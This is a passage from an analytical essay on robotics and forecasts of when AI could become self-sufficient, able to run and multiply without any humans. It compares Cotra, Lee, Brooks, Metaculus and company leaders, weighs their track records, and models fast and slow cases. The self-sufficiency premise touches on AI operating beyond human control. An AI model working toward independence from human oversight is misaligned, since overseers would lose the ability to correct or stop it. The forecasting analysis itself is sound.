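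A separate Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, helps to isolate the robotics. In June 2026, its estimate was August 2030. If a robot that can build a computer unaided can also build a model car, the estimate implies that robots will pass the physical test about two years before the general system arrives. Only 19 people had answered, so this is weak evidence at most.

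The uncertainty within each question is larger than the gap between them. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecasts for the general system ran from November 2027 to December 2041. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the betting site Manifold, uses the same terms and has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, so a few very late possibilities can pull it well past the median.

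### Forecasts about physical work

Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, self-sufficient AI, so their dates can be compared directly. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The probability Lee gives it for the next twenty years is at most a fifth of what Cotra gives it for the next ten. In their interview, he put his median at 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

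Other forecasts concern milestones short of self-sufficiency. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids "with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. He bases this on what he calls his third law of robotics, which he also presented in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025). Under this law, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and about another ten for each additional nine. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) adds that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

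Company leaders are more optimistic, at least in public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots. Factories would have made only about six million by the end of 2030 even if world output had climbed to ten million a year by then, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a jump in demand.

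However, Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which several founders of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations. One compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

Metaculus users have also answered narrower questions, some from a robotics series that Denain and Rivière launched with the site in April 2026. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* concerns a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. The estimated probability of such a robot being available by then rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers only household robots.

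| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI could keep multiplying if every human died | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee, 2026 | The same | Under 10% by about 2046, median about 2076, 10–20% never |
| Brooks, September 2025 | First profitable use of humanoids with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Robots in use with hands that compare well with a person's | After 2036 |
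| Huang, March 2025 | General-purpose humanoids | "A few" years, and less than five |
| Head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Robots on sale that can build a PC unaided | August 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Household humanoids sold | 3.47 million before 2031 |

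The household figure looks high, because Bank of America's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply a total of about 2.4 million humanoids for all uses over the five years. Only 23 people had answered the Metaculus question.

Several of these forecasts could come true together. A $20,000 robot that learns from video might assemble a computer in 2030 and still lose money for its owner in 2034. Even if Brooks were wrong about profitable humanoids by five years, Lee could still be right about self-sufficiency, because keeping a chip factory running is much harder than doing profitable work in a warehouse.

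### How the optimists have done

Elon Musk has set the most specific targets. In March 2025 he told Tesla's staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year and about 50,000 in 2026. MERICS's count leaves only about 1,400 humanoids of any make outside China, so Tesla is very unlikely to have reached 5,000. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development, and that he didn't expect significant production until about the end of the year.

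The 2026 target had by then become very unlikely. Fifty thousand is roughly what Counterpoint forecast for all the world's humanoid makers together. Smart Analytics Global's figures for the first half of the year give Chinese companies 97% of 19,100 shipments, which leaves fewer than 600 for everyone else. (Robots that Tesla built for its own use may not appear in such counts.)

Tesla's driverless taxis followed a similar course in 2025. According to Brooks's scorecard, the service began in Austin with 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which would make about 60. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by December, but Tesla wasn't operating it in any of them.

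Brooks has kept a table of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. He chose the table and judges the forecasts himself, strictly, but many of them were for cars that people could buy and that would drive themselves anywhere, and nobody sells such cars.

It is hard to say whether Waymo's cars manage without people. A passenger in San Francisco can order a car with nobody in it and ride across the city, which is what most people understood by a driverless taxi. But there are people who answer the car's requests for advice, and others who go out to fix small problems. Some of those who go out are casual workers who earn around $20 for a job such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

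During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. The cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo said it would update the cars to handle such junctions more decisively.

A machine can appear to do a job alone years before it can do so without human support. Cotra's definition depends on the later date, even though passengers care about the earlier one, because a fleet that needs people to shut its doors couldn't operate for long without them. Forecasts of self-sufficiency should therefore probably allow more time than a video of a capable robot would suggest, to include the time needed to eliminate the need for support staff.

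### How the sceptics have done

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked it every year since. He thinks the list has held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he marked two robot predictions as correct ahead of time. He had said that robots would not be in use before 2028 for helping old people with tasks such as washing and dressing, or for carrying parcels from a van into a house. He now expects both to take much longer.

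Brooks's record is good, but the format of his predictions makes it look better than it is. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens too soon. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every technology would have a nearly perfect score for decades. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction counts as correct, though he admits that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". His few predictions that something will happen "by" a certain year are riskier. He added "I hope!" to one of them, that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040.

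In his clearest miss, Brooks expected progress to be slower than it was. He predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to get in and out. Waymo had a very similar service in San Francisco eight years before that date. Brooks doesn't fully concede the point, because Waymo uses remote staff and its cars often stop somewhere other than where he asked. Both objections are fair, but someone who had planned a taxi business around his date would have made a serious mistake.

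Other sceptics have made worse predictions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads. The State of AI report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoids would tail off. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The report says it judged the product correctly but misjudged investment, and it now tracks whether customers renew after a pilot.

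Holson's forecast about chores is the most relevant failure because it concerns hands, and robots managed most of the chores sooner than he expected. Even Brooks's description of the present can go out of date. He wrote in January 2026 that the humanoids companies were promising couldn't recharge themselves, but Scientific American had already described one, UBTECH's Walker S2, that changes its own battery.

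In these cases, sceptics tended to be wrong about when a machine would first do something, and optimists about when large numbers of machines would do it reliably. The pattern is rough. Funding for humanoids doesn't fit it, and a handful of well-known examples can't prove a rule. But if it holds for robots, impressive demonstrations will come sooner than Brooks expects, and self-sufficient AI will come later than Cotra expects.

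### Adding up a fast case and a slow case

The disagreement becomes clearer when split into parts. Let $C$ be the date when AI can control robots well enough for nearly any job, $B$ the date when there are robot bodies good enough for it to control, and $D$ the time it then takes to build the robots and hand over the last human jobs. AI becomes self-sufficient at about

$$T=\max(C,B)+D.$$

The maximum is there because good control and good bodies are each of little use without the other. It also makes the sum less favourable than it looks. If control and bodies each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that both would be ready would be only 25%.

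The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts. They take one optimistic and one pessimistic view of each part and follow them through.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| AI can control robots for nearly any job | Start of 2030 | 2036 |
| Bodies are good enough | Start of 2030 | 2050 |
| Time to build enough robots | 4 years | 15 years |
| Time to hand over the last human jobs | 2 years | 10 years |
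| AI is self-sufficient | Start of 2036 | 2075 |

In the fast case, Binder is right that today's robot bodies are nearly good enough, and control catches up a little sooner than Metaculus's date for building a computer. World output of humanoids doubles each year from 50,000 in 2026 to 400,000 in 2029. It doubles once more in 2030, while companies put up factories, and then grows 3.5 times a year, the low end of Denain and Rivière's range after a jump in demand. Output over the four years is

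$$0.8+2.8+9.8+34.3\approx 48\text{ million}.$$

That is in line with Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep AI running now. The last two years come from her view that adoption in the AI industry would lag ability by at most a couple of years.

The weakest part of this case is probably the final year of production. Making 34 million humanoids would take about 206 million planetary reducers, nearly 70 times what the world makes now. The case also assumes that mines, chip factories and power stations change over as fast as the robots arrive. It matches Cotra's ten years partly because it uses her assumptions, so the match isn't evidence that she's right.

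It rules out Cotra's other date, early 2031, unless AI needs far fewer robots or finds a quicker route. One route she considers is that AI might develop microscopic self-copying machines before it has enough robots. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this, but Lee doubts that AI would discover such technology so quickly.

In the slow case, AI can control the robots by 2036, since Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if it had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. The robots' bodies take longer. Brooks hopes for dexterous hands by 2040, and the slow case allows another ten years for a robot that also has a person's endurance and is cheap to repair. Going from that prototype to hundreds of millions of robots takes another fifteen years, the middle of Lee's estimate. The last ten years are for the scattered jobs that he thinks will be hardest to automate.

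Brooks would find even this quick in one respect. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues that technologies such as electricity in the home and container shipping reshaped the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made that mistake in all his examples. But his own scorecard includes a counterexample to slow deployment, though not to slow economic change. SpaceX's total of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, far faster than he expected. At that rate, the total doubles about every two years, which is half as fast as humanoid output grows at the start of the fast case.

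The two cases end 39 years apart. They differ by 20 years on when robots will be ready, 11 on how long it takes to build them and 8 on how long it takes to automate the last human jobs. If robots were ready in 2030 but the later steps went slowly, AI would become self-sufficient in 2055. If robots were ready only in 2050 but the later steps went fast, it would be 2056. Either side could therefore be right about robot readiness or about the later steps and still be about 20 years off.

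In the slow case, better control software would help only if it also made up for poor bodies or helped to design better ones. Evidence about bodies is therefore especially valuable, and some of it is encouraging. A Sawyer, a one-armed robot that Brooks's former company sold to factories, had run for 35,236 hours when it stopped work in Oregon in late 2025. That is four years of continuous running, a year more than Todd assumes for a humanoid. But a Sawyer has no legs and usually has a simple gripper, so it lacks the joints that Lee and Brooks worry about most.

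### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee were asked what they would expect to see within two or three years. Cotra would change her forecast to a later date if general-purpose robot control stopped improving. Lee would change his to an earlier one if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if the robots were fairly poor.

Lee and Cotra disagree about whether specialised machines count as progress towards managing without people. Lee expects such machines to leave part of each job to a person, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will remain necessary. If humanoids were directly replacing a growing share of workers, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of the AI production stack.

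By these tests, the evidence from 2026 favours Cotra's view on control, as DeepMind reported large improvements over its previous robot model. The evidence on humanoids is mixed. Output was on course to triple, but few of the new robots were going to factories and warehouses, where Lee would find an increase most informative.
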